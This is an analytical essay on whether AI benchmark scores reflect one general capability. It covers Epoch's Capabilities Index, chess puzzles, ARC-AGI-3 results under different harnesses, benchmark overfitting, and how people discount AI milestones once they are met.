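| Epoch AI | Models with at least eight scores | Principal components | One component with about half, and a borderline second |
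| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | One factor with 75% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the methods and tests differ. Epoch, for example, had to estimate many missing scores before its analysis. But every study found that most abilities rose together. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, but the tasks behind them were mostly positively correlated, so the factors aren't evidence of three unrelated abilities.

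*ADELE technical blog* interprets the disagreement about the number of factors as a sign that researchers have not met the conditions for using factor analysis, one of which is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists needed decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different one. A factor can only be as general as the tests it is drawn from. If all ten tests in a study set written problems in mathematics, science and programming, their common factor shows how well models solve written problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own result, the 75%, as evidence for a general capability, but also as a sign of a similar weakness in current benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing.

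### The Epoch Capabilities Index

If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a single number can summarise each model. Epoch AI publishes such a number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, which is meant to compare models that have not been tested on the same benchmark, including models from different years. Models from different years are hard to compare on one benchmark because a new model may get nearly full marks on an old benchmark and an old model may score zero on a new one.

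Their formula gives model m's expected score on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The logistic function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%.

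In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope (α) of 0.1, their difficulties (D) are 140 and 165, and a model's capability (C) rises from 150 to 160. On the easier benchmark, α × (C − D) rises from 0.1 × 10 = 1 to 0.1 × 20 = 2. On the harder one, it rises from −1.5 to −0.5.

| Benchmark | Difficulty | Score at capability 150 | Score at capability 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 140 | 73% | 88% |
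| Harder | 165 | 18% | 38% |

Both scores rise because both depend on C, so one score is enough to predict the other. A model that scores 50% on the harder benchmark must have a capability of 165, so its expected score on the easier one is about 92%. If a benchmark had a slope of zero, every model would have the same expected score on it, and a model's result would not help predict its results on other benchmarks. In this formula, a milestone is correlated with general capability if its slope is positive.

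Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. A program then searched for the values of capability (C), difficulty (D) and α that brought the expected scores as close as possible to the real ones. The data don't fix the scale, because adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch set the scale by fixing the capability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and that of GPT-5 at 150.

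The formula assumes a single general capability, so the index it produces is not evidence that such a capability exists. The evidence is how well the formula fits the scores. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for an average of 81% of the variance, but it had been fitted to those same scores. In a more persuasive check, Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the length of task each model can complete, which the research group METR measures by how long the task takes a person. They used about 60% of the models to find the relationship and the rest to test it. Capability accounted for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of task length, compared with 75% for scores on GPQA Diamond, a single science benchmark.

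Earlier attempts at a single measure of capability, including one by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in 2024, assumed that capability depends on other factors, such as the amount of computing used in training. Even without this assumption, Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had risen steadily over time.

Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, and some of the usual cautions about IQ also apply to it. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that the size of a step depends on the assumptions behind the scale. Going from 115 to 130 on an IQ test is not necessarily the same gain in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, and ten points of ECI may not be the same gain everywhere on the scale either. The choice of tests matters as well. Splitting one benchmark in half and entering the halves separately would make it count almost twice.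 The index does not measure physical tasks such as folding laundry. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and is far from covering all economically useful work.

### Chess engines and language models that play chess

A chess engine's rating doesn't predict its other abilities. The best engines play far better than any person, but none of them can translate, so a higher rating doesn't go with better translation. Epoch says a highly specialised model may get a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) even if it is very capable in its own field. If Epoch could test a chess engine, the engine would get a very low score.

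Language models also play chess, so the same skill can be compared in two kinds of system. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, had more than 50 language models play 30 games each against an opponent that chose its moves at random. On each turn a model could ask to see the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. Models trained specially for reasoning won 45.4% of their games on average, and other models won 0.7%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at its medium setting, won every game.

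Most of the failures had little to do with chess. The models without reasoning training lost 71.9% of their games by failing to follow the instructions, for example by never submitting a valid move. GPT-4o avoided that but drew 90% of its games, most of them probably by reaching the 100-move limit.

A few of the best models then played a chess engine with adjustable strength. The strongest, o3 at its low setting, earned an estimated rating of 758, slightly above the average player on Chess.com and far below a master. Kolasani and colleagues contrast this with mathematics and programming, where language models were already approaching expert level. A person that good at mathematics and programming would probably play much better after a few months of chess.

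Kolasani and colleagues also compared the models' chess results with their scores on LiveCodeBench, a test of competitive programming. The correlation was 0.686, with a p-value of 0.0888, above the usual 0.05 cutoff for statistical significance. These figures imply a sample of about seven models. The chess scores also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the game. One model's score rose from 73.3% to 96.7% when they put the board and the legal moves directly into its instructions. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how well the models use tools.

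Epoch's chess test avoids most of these complications. Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) describes a set of 100 positions generated by a program, so none of them appear elsewhere. Each has one best move, according to the engine Stockfish. The model receives the position as a line of text and has to name that move. Epoch gave 20 of the puzzles to each of five human players. The two highest scorers, one of them rated 2400, both got 75% right.

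Among the leading models, chess ability and general capability have risen together. When Epoch published its chess puzzle test in December 2025, no leading model had reached 40%. In October 2026 Epoch released a second version and re-ran most of the models. The best score on that version is now 83%, about level with the two best players after allowing for their puzzles being somewhat harder than the full set. Over roughly the same period, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose from 153 to 173.

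The result is less clear-cut among models with similar ECI scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 Pro* and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* pages each compare several such models.

| Developer | Released | ECI | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | 148 | 10% |
| OpenAI | August 2025 | 150 | 36% |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | 151 | 48% |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | 156 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | February 2026 | 156 | 51% |
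| OpenAI | December 2025 | 157 | 60% |

The two models with an ECI of 156 solved 21% and 51% of the puzzles, so the index predicts an individual model's chess poorly. But each company's later models did better than its earlier ones. Anthropic's score doubled as its ECI rose by eight points, and OpenAI's went from 36% to 60% as its ECI rose by seven. Across all six models, the correlation between ECI and chess is about 0.56. Six models are too few to rule out chance, and Epoch chose them for comparison pages rather than as a sample. Still, the results suggest that a language model's chess reflects both its general capability and something specific to its developer.

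A language model might also do well by remembering positions rather than working out moves. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) designed a test to separate the two. They sorted positions by how similar they were to those likely to be in a model's training data, from common ones that it could solve from memory to new ones that require reasoning from first principles. A high score on only the common positions would be little evidence of reasoning ability in other subjects.

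### Why the scores rise together

The correlations between benchmarks are real, but they might not mean that one ability helps with another. Newer language models usually have more computing, more data and better training than older ones, and this can raise unrelated abilities at the same time. The following scores are invented:

| Model | Year | Programming | Describing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
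| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between the two abilities is 0.92. Within each year it is −1, because the model that is better at programming is worse at describing pictures. The overall correlation shows only that models improved at both between 2023 and 2025, not that programming ability helps with describing pictures. Similarly, height and reading ability are correlated among children because both increase with age.

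Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, calculated from the order in which they rank the models. The median was 0.68 for benchmarks from different fields, such as mathematics and programming, and 0.79 for benchmarks within the same field. Epoch warns that the range of release dates strongly affects these figures. METR's task-length results, for instance, span models from a version of GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models separated by years differ on almost any task. Part of the reason language models have a larger common factor than people may be that the studies include models of such different quality. A study that tested toddlers and graduates together would also find a very strong common factor.

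*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do that work across many abilities because customers want models that can do many things. The article gives AlphaGo as an example of a system from the contingent world. Text prediction's early success looked more like the deep world, because models trained on fairly unselected web pages beat specialised programs at many language tasks.

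Its best statistical evidence for the contingent world is the second component in its analysis, which it calls "Claudiness". Models that score high on this component are good at long computer tasks and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all versions of Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, had concentrated on programming. If programming ability carried over fully to mathematics, Claude should have excelled at mathematics too. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their formula. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark, and several did worse on a picture-based one, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

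This is weak evidence, as Epoch says. The second component was barely distinguishable from noise, and the general one was much larger. The evidence is also compatible with a mixture of the two worlds, in which training on one subject helps with others, but less than direct training on them would.

Developers can raise one score without raising the rest. *ChessQA* (2025) describes MATE, a project that further trained language models on chess positions with expert explanations. These models beat leading commercial models at choosing the best move, but they probably would not beat them at law or medicine. If a company trained its next model this way, the model's chess score would no longer be a useful guide to its other abilities, even though chess scores had been for earlier models.

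To find out whether abilities rise together, Epoch proposes giving models an unusual test that they can't have trained on and checking whether the results follow general capability. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the models have trained on. Chess puzzles partly qualify, since the positions are new, but the web is full of chess games and any developer could add more to the training data. Epoch also notes that people tend to pay attention to tests on which the best models do badly, so a collection of well-known unusual tests would be a biased sample.

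### Uneven profiles

Even with a large common factor, a model can be surprisingly weak at some tasks. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* compares Gemini 3 Pro, which has an ECI of 153, with Anthropic's model of September 2025, which has 148. Anthropic's model scored slightly higher on GDPval, a test of tasks from a range of professions, at 43% to 40%, but did much worse on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. It also scored only 2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while GPT-5, whose ECI is just two points higher, scored 22%. But Anthropic's model and GPT-5 scored almost the same on SimpleBench, a test of everyday reasoning, at 54% and 57%.

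A model's abilities can be uneven within a single subject. *ChessQA* cites studies that gave models the same chess position as text and as a picture and found consistent differences in performance. A person who understands a position can usually work with it in either form. A model that has reached a milestone with text therefore needs to be tested separately with pictures before anyone can assume it would reach the milestone that way too.

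Moravec's paradox makes it even harder to measure people and machines on one scale. A model with the same average score as a person may solve problems the person can't and fail at others the person finds trivial, so the matching average doesn't show that the model's abilities are roughly human.

### What one success predicts

A correlation found in one kind of system is only a guide to others of the same kind. Suppose that several systems score 80% on Epoch's chess puzzles. The conclusion depends on what each of them is:

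| System that scores 80% | What to expect of it on other tasks |
|---|---|
| Chess engine | No ability at all |
| Language model with heavy extra training in chess | About what one would have expected without the chess score |
| Language model without such training | Probably high scores on other difficult written tests |

The last row is a probability, and the uneven profiles show how wrong it can be for a particular task. Deep Blue's victory could not have supported nearly as strong a prediction. In Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 for a chess engine and higher for a language model without special training, because the general improvement behind the model's score would probably improve its results on other tests too.

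The same reasoning applies to milestones that machines have already met. AlphaProof's olympiad result gave no reason to expect it could write a history essay. Gemini Deep Think's result was better evidence of broad ability, though its extra training in proof makes it hard to tell how much better. A robot or a system with a new design might not belong to any group for which these correlations are known. Its builders would have to test it on many different tasks before they could treat success at one as evidence that it would succeed at the others.

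## ARC-AGI and tests of learning new tasks

In the 2019 paper that criticised the inference from chess, Chollet proposed instead measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that are new to it. He argued that a machine's skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is itself to learn a broad range of skills. He published a set of puzzles based on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he later founded with Mike Knoop, has released two more versions. The best score on the third version rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in less than six months, although the 99.9% depends on what the testers let the model retain.

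### The definition, term by term

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", with allowance for priors, experience and generalisation difficulty:

- Skill is how well the system does at a particular task.
- The scope is the range of tasks on which someone wants to judge the system. It could be as narrow as board games or as broad as everything people can learn.
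- Priors are what the system knows before it starts on a task, whether it was born with the knowledge or its builders put it there.
- Experience is the practice the system gets.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much the situations in the test differ from those the system has already met.

Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it reaches greater skill, in less familiar situations, with less prior knowledge and practice. Suppose two people reach the same standard at a new card game, one after five hands and the other after fifty. The first is the more efficient learner, unless she has spent years playing a very similar game. Deep Blue does badly by this measure because its builders supplied nearly all its knowledge of chess. AlphaZero received much less knowledge but needed millions of games. Chollet says that with unlimited prior knowledge or training data, developers can "buy" as much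 skill as they like.

He doesn't regard human intelligence as general in an absolute sense either. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. They are also effectively unable to navigate in four dimensions. He therefore thinks a test of general intelligence should cover the range of tasks people can handle and compare machines with people.

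A fair comparison also has to control for prior knowledge. ARC puzzles assume only what some developmental psychologists call core knowledge, which people appear to have from birth or soon after. It includes simple notions of number and geometry, as well as the ideas that objects hold together and persist and that some things pursue goals. Chollet excluded language and even arrows, because people have to learn what those mean.

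### A worked puzzle

An ARC puzzle shows a few example pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives two to six as the usual number of examples and 30 by 30 cells as the largest grid size. This invented puzzle is much smaller. The letters stand for green, red and blue, and the dots for empty cells.

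```
Example 1
. . . . R         . . . . .
. G G . .    →    . G G . .
. G . . .         . G . . .
. . . B B         . . . . .
```

Example 2
. . . R R         . . . R R
G . . R R    →    . . . R R
G . . . .         . . . . .
. . B . .         . . . . .

Test
G . B B B
G . . . B    →    ?
. . . . .
. . R . .
```

The first example fits at least three rules: keep the green shape, keep the leftmost shape, or keep the largest shape. In the second example, the green shape is also the leftmost, and it disappears, which leaves only "keep the largest shape". The answer to the test is therefore the blue shape alone. The next puzzle would have a different rule, so remembering this one would not help much.

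### The first two versions

The first public competition, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20% of the private test puzzles through a brute-force search of combinations of hand-written operations. Progress was slow for several years, even though language models were improving rapidly at other tests. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a 2026 survey, identifies 2024 as the year when progress sped up. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its third version, explains the delay by arguing that language models without step-by-step reasoning can only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data.

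The 2024 competition offered more than $1 million in prizes, and the winning score was 53.5%. The breakthrough was test-time training, in which a program trains its model further while working on the test puzzles. That December, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles.

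ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or require more steps. More than 400 untrained people tried them, to make sure every puzzle was solvable. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The grand prize required 85%, a mark that general-purpose models passed within months.

| | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
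|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2019 | March 2025 | March 2026 |
| Format | Grid puzzles | Harder grid puzzles | Games without instructions |
| Typical human time | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | A few minutes for most games |
| Best score in first competition | About 20% | 24% | Results due December 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't matter. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the controls do, what the rules are and how to win. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

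The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. They avoided numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go". They ran random play for up to a million steps to make sure it could not beat any level after the first. They also looked for single programs that could solve two games. If such a program was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

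The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the formula for each level:

score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The score for a level can't exceed 100%. If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 earns 25%, and one that takes 100 earns 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. The test therefore measures how much experience of the game a model needs, but not how much computing it uses or how much it knew beforehand. Chollet's definition accounts for prior knowledge as well as experience, so the score covers only part of that definition.

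People have solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Someone who finished every level with 44% more actions than the baseline would get about that score.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, all the leading models scored below 1%. After ARC Prize revised the scores in April, the best was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July the record had risen to 1.5% with Claude Opus 4.8 and then 7.8% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, an essay on the GPT-5.6 Sol result, Alberto extended the trend and expected models to saturate the benchmark by the end of the year. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's next model, 62.7% and 99.9%,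 both on unpublished games.

### What the harness lets a model remember

The two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. It passes each picture of the game to the model, carries out the model's move, and determines what information the model keeps for the next move.

OpenAI had complained about this in July. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its moves with brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it already used in its products. One kept the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

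ARC Prize now reports results with both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes that a model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. The table shows some of GPT-6 Astra's results, with the cost of each full run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
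|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest with the Standard harness. Running it with either harness cost far more than paying people. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

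Astra's 62.7% is the better figure for comparing it with earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people, including TNW's own reporters, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. Even on the like-for-like measure, the record doubled between July and September.

The adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a person learning a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapter gives the model no information about the games. Chollet applied a similar standard when he responded to OpenAI's July result. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he accepted general-purpose settings that "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and are available to every customer. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing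 knowledge of its format.

When a model scores well with a custom harness, people can credit the machine with what its programmers learned, as they did with Deep Blue. In two tests, the people who wrote the harness had done most of the learning. In April, when no model could reach 1% without such help, ARC Prize's staff put as much of their own knowledge as they could into what they called a "Human Intelligence Harness" and scored 95.3% on the public games. In the other test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a harness that people had written for it, and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

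Astra can also write such software for itself. In a separate trial that let it run its own code, it built a new set of tools for each game. For a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for fighting and for predicting the guards' movements. Astra, not engineers, wrote these tools, so they are evidence of its own ability to learn. But the human testers had no such tools, so their results can't be compared directly with Astra's in this trial.

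### Warning sign and proof

Semafor reported on 8 April 2026 that the foundation said its new test would signal when true AGI arrives. Chollet had told the magazine Fast Company that any rapid improvement in scores would be real progress towards AGI. Five months later, after scores had improved very rapidly, ARC Prize said that Astra represented "meaningful progress towards generalization" but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI".

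Chollet's remark and ARC Prize's later statement don't conflict. He had described the benchmark as a fairly weak warning sign, since real progress can still leave AGI a long way off. In September the foundation declined to treat the benchmark as proof of AGI, and said it had made clear at the launch that a near-perfect score would not be proof. By its account, it did not change the rules after seeing the result.

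Semafor's version is harder to reconcile with the September statement. If the test is meant to signal the arrival of AGI, then either Astra is AGI or the signal was false. But this was a journalist's summary, and the foundation claims less in its own paper. There it describes the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, and expects to need new versions as AI improves. Any single version is therefore a poor signal of AGI, because a near-perfect score may only mean that the next version is needed.

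ARC Prize also treats the benchmark as a precondition for AGI, believing that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. Astra has not yet done so. It scores 62.7% with that harness, although its score with the adapter is almost perfect.

The foundation is also cautious because of the test's scope. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With the adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that Astra learns efficiently within these games, but the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike running a business or bringing up a child. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which reviews claims that Astra is AGI, notes that no empirical test for AGI is generally accepted.

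ARC Prize made one wrong prediction, that models which managed to solve a game would still need many more actions than people. The main difficulty was working out the rules, and ARC Prize found that once a leading model has done this, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

### Learning new tasks or practising the format

A high score could mean that a model has become better at learning unfamiliar tasks, or that its developer trained it on so many similar games that the test was no longer unfamiliar. In Chollet's terms, that training adds to the model's priors and experience and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the same score indicates less intelligence.

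There is a good case that the test worked. Astra could not have memorised the private games, and it received no instructions. It is also a general-purpose model that had recently made large gains in research mathematics, a very different subject. The first version of ARC-AGI has a reasonable record too. It detected the arrival of reasoning models, according to the foundation's paper, and useful coding agents followed within about a year. But it gave little advance notice, because OpenAI had announced o1, its first reasoning model, three months before o3's result.

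The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, believes that developers' models have overfitted to the older versions, either by accident or on purpose. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6. ARC uses those numbers for the colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering, so the model must have seen a good deal of ARC data in training.

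A developer can prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. The developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. Repeating this millions of times may cover the possible rules so thoroughly that few private puzzles are really new. The foundation now recommends that private tests differ in kind from the published examples.

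A high score on ARC-AGI-1 doesn't prove general intelligence, because special-purpose programs can also do well on it, as they did at chess. In September 2026 Cognizant described a network that learned only from ARC data and had 75 million parameters, tiny by the standards of language models. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles, and training and testing together took little more than four hours on one chip. OpenAI's o3 scored a similar 75.7%, although on a different, private set. The small network can do nothing except ARC puzzles, and it scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2.

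For ARC-AGI-3, the evidence of practice is more circumstantial. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 for the format, because it developed the model after the format became public. The timing is weak evidence, since ARC Prize previewed the format in July 2025 and several models released after that still scored below 1%.

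Witness, a private benchmark of similar games by Guanghan Ning, offers a better clue to the cause of the ARC-AGI-3 gain. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game with common mechanics, its output described the hidden rules before its first move, which suggests that it had learned them in training. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this is consistent with training on data from the same genre, but his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

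Both explanations can be partly true. Practice on many unfamiliar games might teach a model to explore, test guesses and recover from mistakes, skills that would also help it use unfamiliar software or a new laboratory instrument. The important question is how far the benefit extends beyond such games.

Another high score on ARC-AGI-3 would not answer the question, because both explanations predict one. The developers could get much closer by training two copies of a model, leaving the practice games out of one copy's training, and testing both on ARC-AGI-3 and on unfamiliar tasks that look nothing like it. If the copy without practice did worse only on ARC-AGI-3, the practice had mainly taught the format. If it did worse on everything, the practice had taught something more general. If the two did equally well on ARC-AGI-3, practice could not explain the high scores.

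Outsiders can't run this experiment, but they can test a finished model on new games whose format its developer has never seen. The next version of ARC-AGI could provide such a test if its format is different enough and the first trials happen before that format is public. The last change of format was from grid puzzles to games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored over 90% on both sets of puzzles but only 7.8% on the games, and the harness accounts for only part of the gap. If Astra's score also falls sharply on the next version, that would suggest that much of its success on the games came from familiarity with the format.

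## Discounting milestones after they are met, and what that does to warnings

ARC Prize said in advance that a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a machine was an AGI. More often, people lower their opinion of a milestone only after a machine has reached it, a pattern known as the AI effect. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in *Machines Who Think* that once a machine solves a problem, people stop counting the solution as evidence of intelligence. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly observed in 2002 that people who understand how a system works often regard it as "just computation".

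If people discount each milestone as soon as it is met, even a good list of milestones won't warn anyone of AGI. But some milestones deserve to be discounted, as chess did, so it helps to be able to tell a fair revision from an excuse.

### Why early successes deserve a discount

People use "the AI effect" for two different habits. The first is to stop calling a technology AI when it works. Researchers once treated reading printed text and transcribing speech as central problems of AI, but when programs did both reliably, users came to think of them as ordinary software. The milestone still counts as met despite the new label. The second habit is to decide, after a program has done a task, that the task never needed intelligence. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is famous for the quip "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". If that were the rule, no milestone could ever count as a sign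 of AI, because meeting it would disqualify it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, pointed out in 2017 that changing the standard after a milestone is met can be reasonable. People don't know in advance which tasks have shortcuts, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated.

Some invented numbers show how strong this selection can be. Suppose a list has 100 tasks, and special-purpose programs can take a shortcut on 20 of them. After some years, engineers have solved 90% of the tasks with shortcuts and 5% of the rest:

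20 × 0.9 = 18 and 80 × 0.05 = 4

Of the 22 tasks solved, 18 (82%) had a shortcut, compared with 20% of the whole list, so most early successes will be disappointing. The discount should shrink as engineers solve more tasks. Once they have solved all 20 tasks with shortcuts and half of the other 80, only a third of the successes will have come from shortcuts.

### Alexander's three explanations

Scott Alexander's 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI* reviews the history of discounted milestones. Besides chess and pronouns, he mentions art, poetry, new proofs and hard scientific problems, all of which he says fell "in the most ambiguous way possible". AlphaFold, for example, worked out protein shapes, but in a way that seemed merely mechanical. He recalls that when he studied philosophy in about 2004, many philosophers thought that a computer was probably conscious if it claimed to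 be without anyone having deliberately programmed it to. Language models without their developers' filters constantly claim to be conscious, and people assume that they are imitating humans.

He gives three possible explanations:

- It is unexpectedly easy to mimic intelligence without having it.
- People are too proud ever to grant that a machine is intelligent.
- Intelligence breaks down into parts that don't seem intelligent, such as search and pattern matching, so it looks like a trick once someone understands it.

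Alexander accepts all three but leans towards the last. He says a single advance tends to feel like a mere trick, but dismissing many together feels more like moving the goalposts.

If a machine only mimics an ability, it should fail in places where the real ability would succeed, and somebody can look for those failures. If people discount milestones out of pride, they will reject the machine whatever it does. If intelligence always breaks down into unintelligent parts, any full account of a mechanism will disappoint people, presumably including an account of the brain. "It's only pattern matching" is therefore a poor reason to withdraw a milestone unless the machine also fails at something.

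Alexander also expected that an AI paper would one day meet a real journal's standard without convincing anybody of anything. That now looks too strong, because some prominent people were convinced by 2026, but the public reaction was often as flat as he expected. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* says that GPT-4.5's success at the Turing test in 2025 barely made the news. A friend of the article's author thought that most people in 1995 would have called today's AI humanlike.

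### A rule for telling fair revisions from unfair ones

Two questions separate most of the good objections from the bad ones. Did somebody state the objection before the machine succeeded? And does it predict a failure that others can check? Here are four older objections:

| Objection | Stated beforehand? | Predicts a checkable failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue can't say what checkmate is (Davis) | Yes, before the 1997 match | Yes |
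| Brute-force methods will solve pronoun puzzles without understanding (Hofstadter) | Yes, in 2011 | Yes, on altered versions of the puzzles |
| Chess doesn't require thought (Hofstadter) | No, he had expected the opposite | Yes, at anything other than chess |
| The program is just computation | Sometimes | No |

Davis's objection and Hofstadter's doubts about pronouns meet both criteria. Hofstadter's remark about chess came late but was still correct. Seeing how a machine does a task provides new information that it would be silly to ignore. Someone who objects late should admit that the original milestone was a mistake and name another test that would change their mind. Otherwise they can keep discounting milestones forever after they are met.

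An objection can also be old and sincere but impossible to check. John Searle, for example, argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. No performance could refute that view, so it gives no reason to prefer one list of milestones to another.

The term "artificial general intelligence" was a revision that passes the test. According to Scientific American, the physicist Mark Gubrud introduced it in 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, and it became popular in the 2000s as a name for competence across many domains. Anyone could check that Deep Blue failed that standard. The standard was also public well before the first large language models, so applying it to them is not moving the goalposts.

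### The argument in *Nature*

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary by two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). *Nature* had invited it, according to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego. The commentary answers yes, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes its conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

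Their evidence covers very different kinds of work, and Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* reproduces part of it. GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test. Language models reached gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, helped leading mathematicians prove theorems, and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments confirmed. In one comparison, readers preferred literary texts by language models to those by human experts.

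Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest where it asks for people and machines to be treated equally. They assume that people have general intelligence and that it comes in degrees. People who can't prove theorems or speak French still count as generally intelligent, so a few gaps shouldn't disqualify a machine. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026) quotes their complaint about hypotheses that "retreat before each new success, always predicting failure just beyond current achievements". They call this a dogmatic commitment to scepticism, which fairly describes anyone who keeps replacing one failed objection with another.

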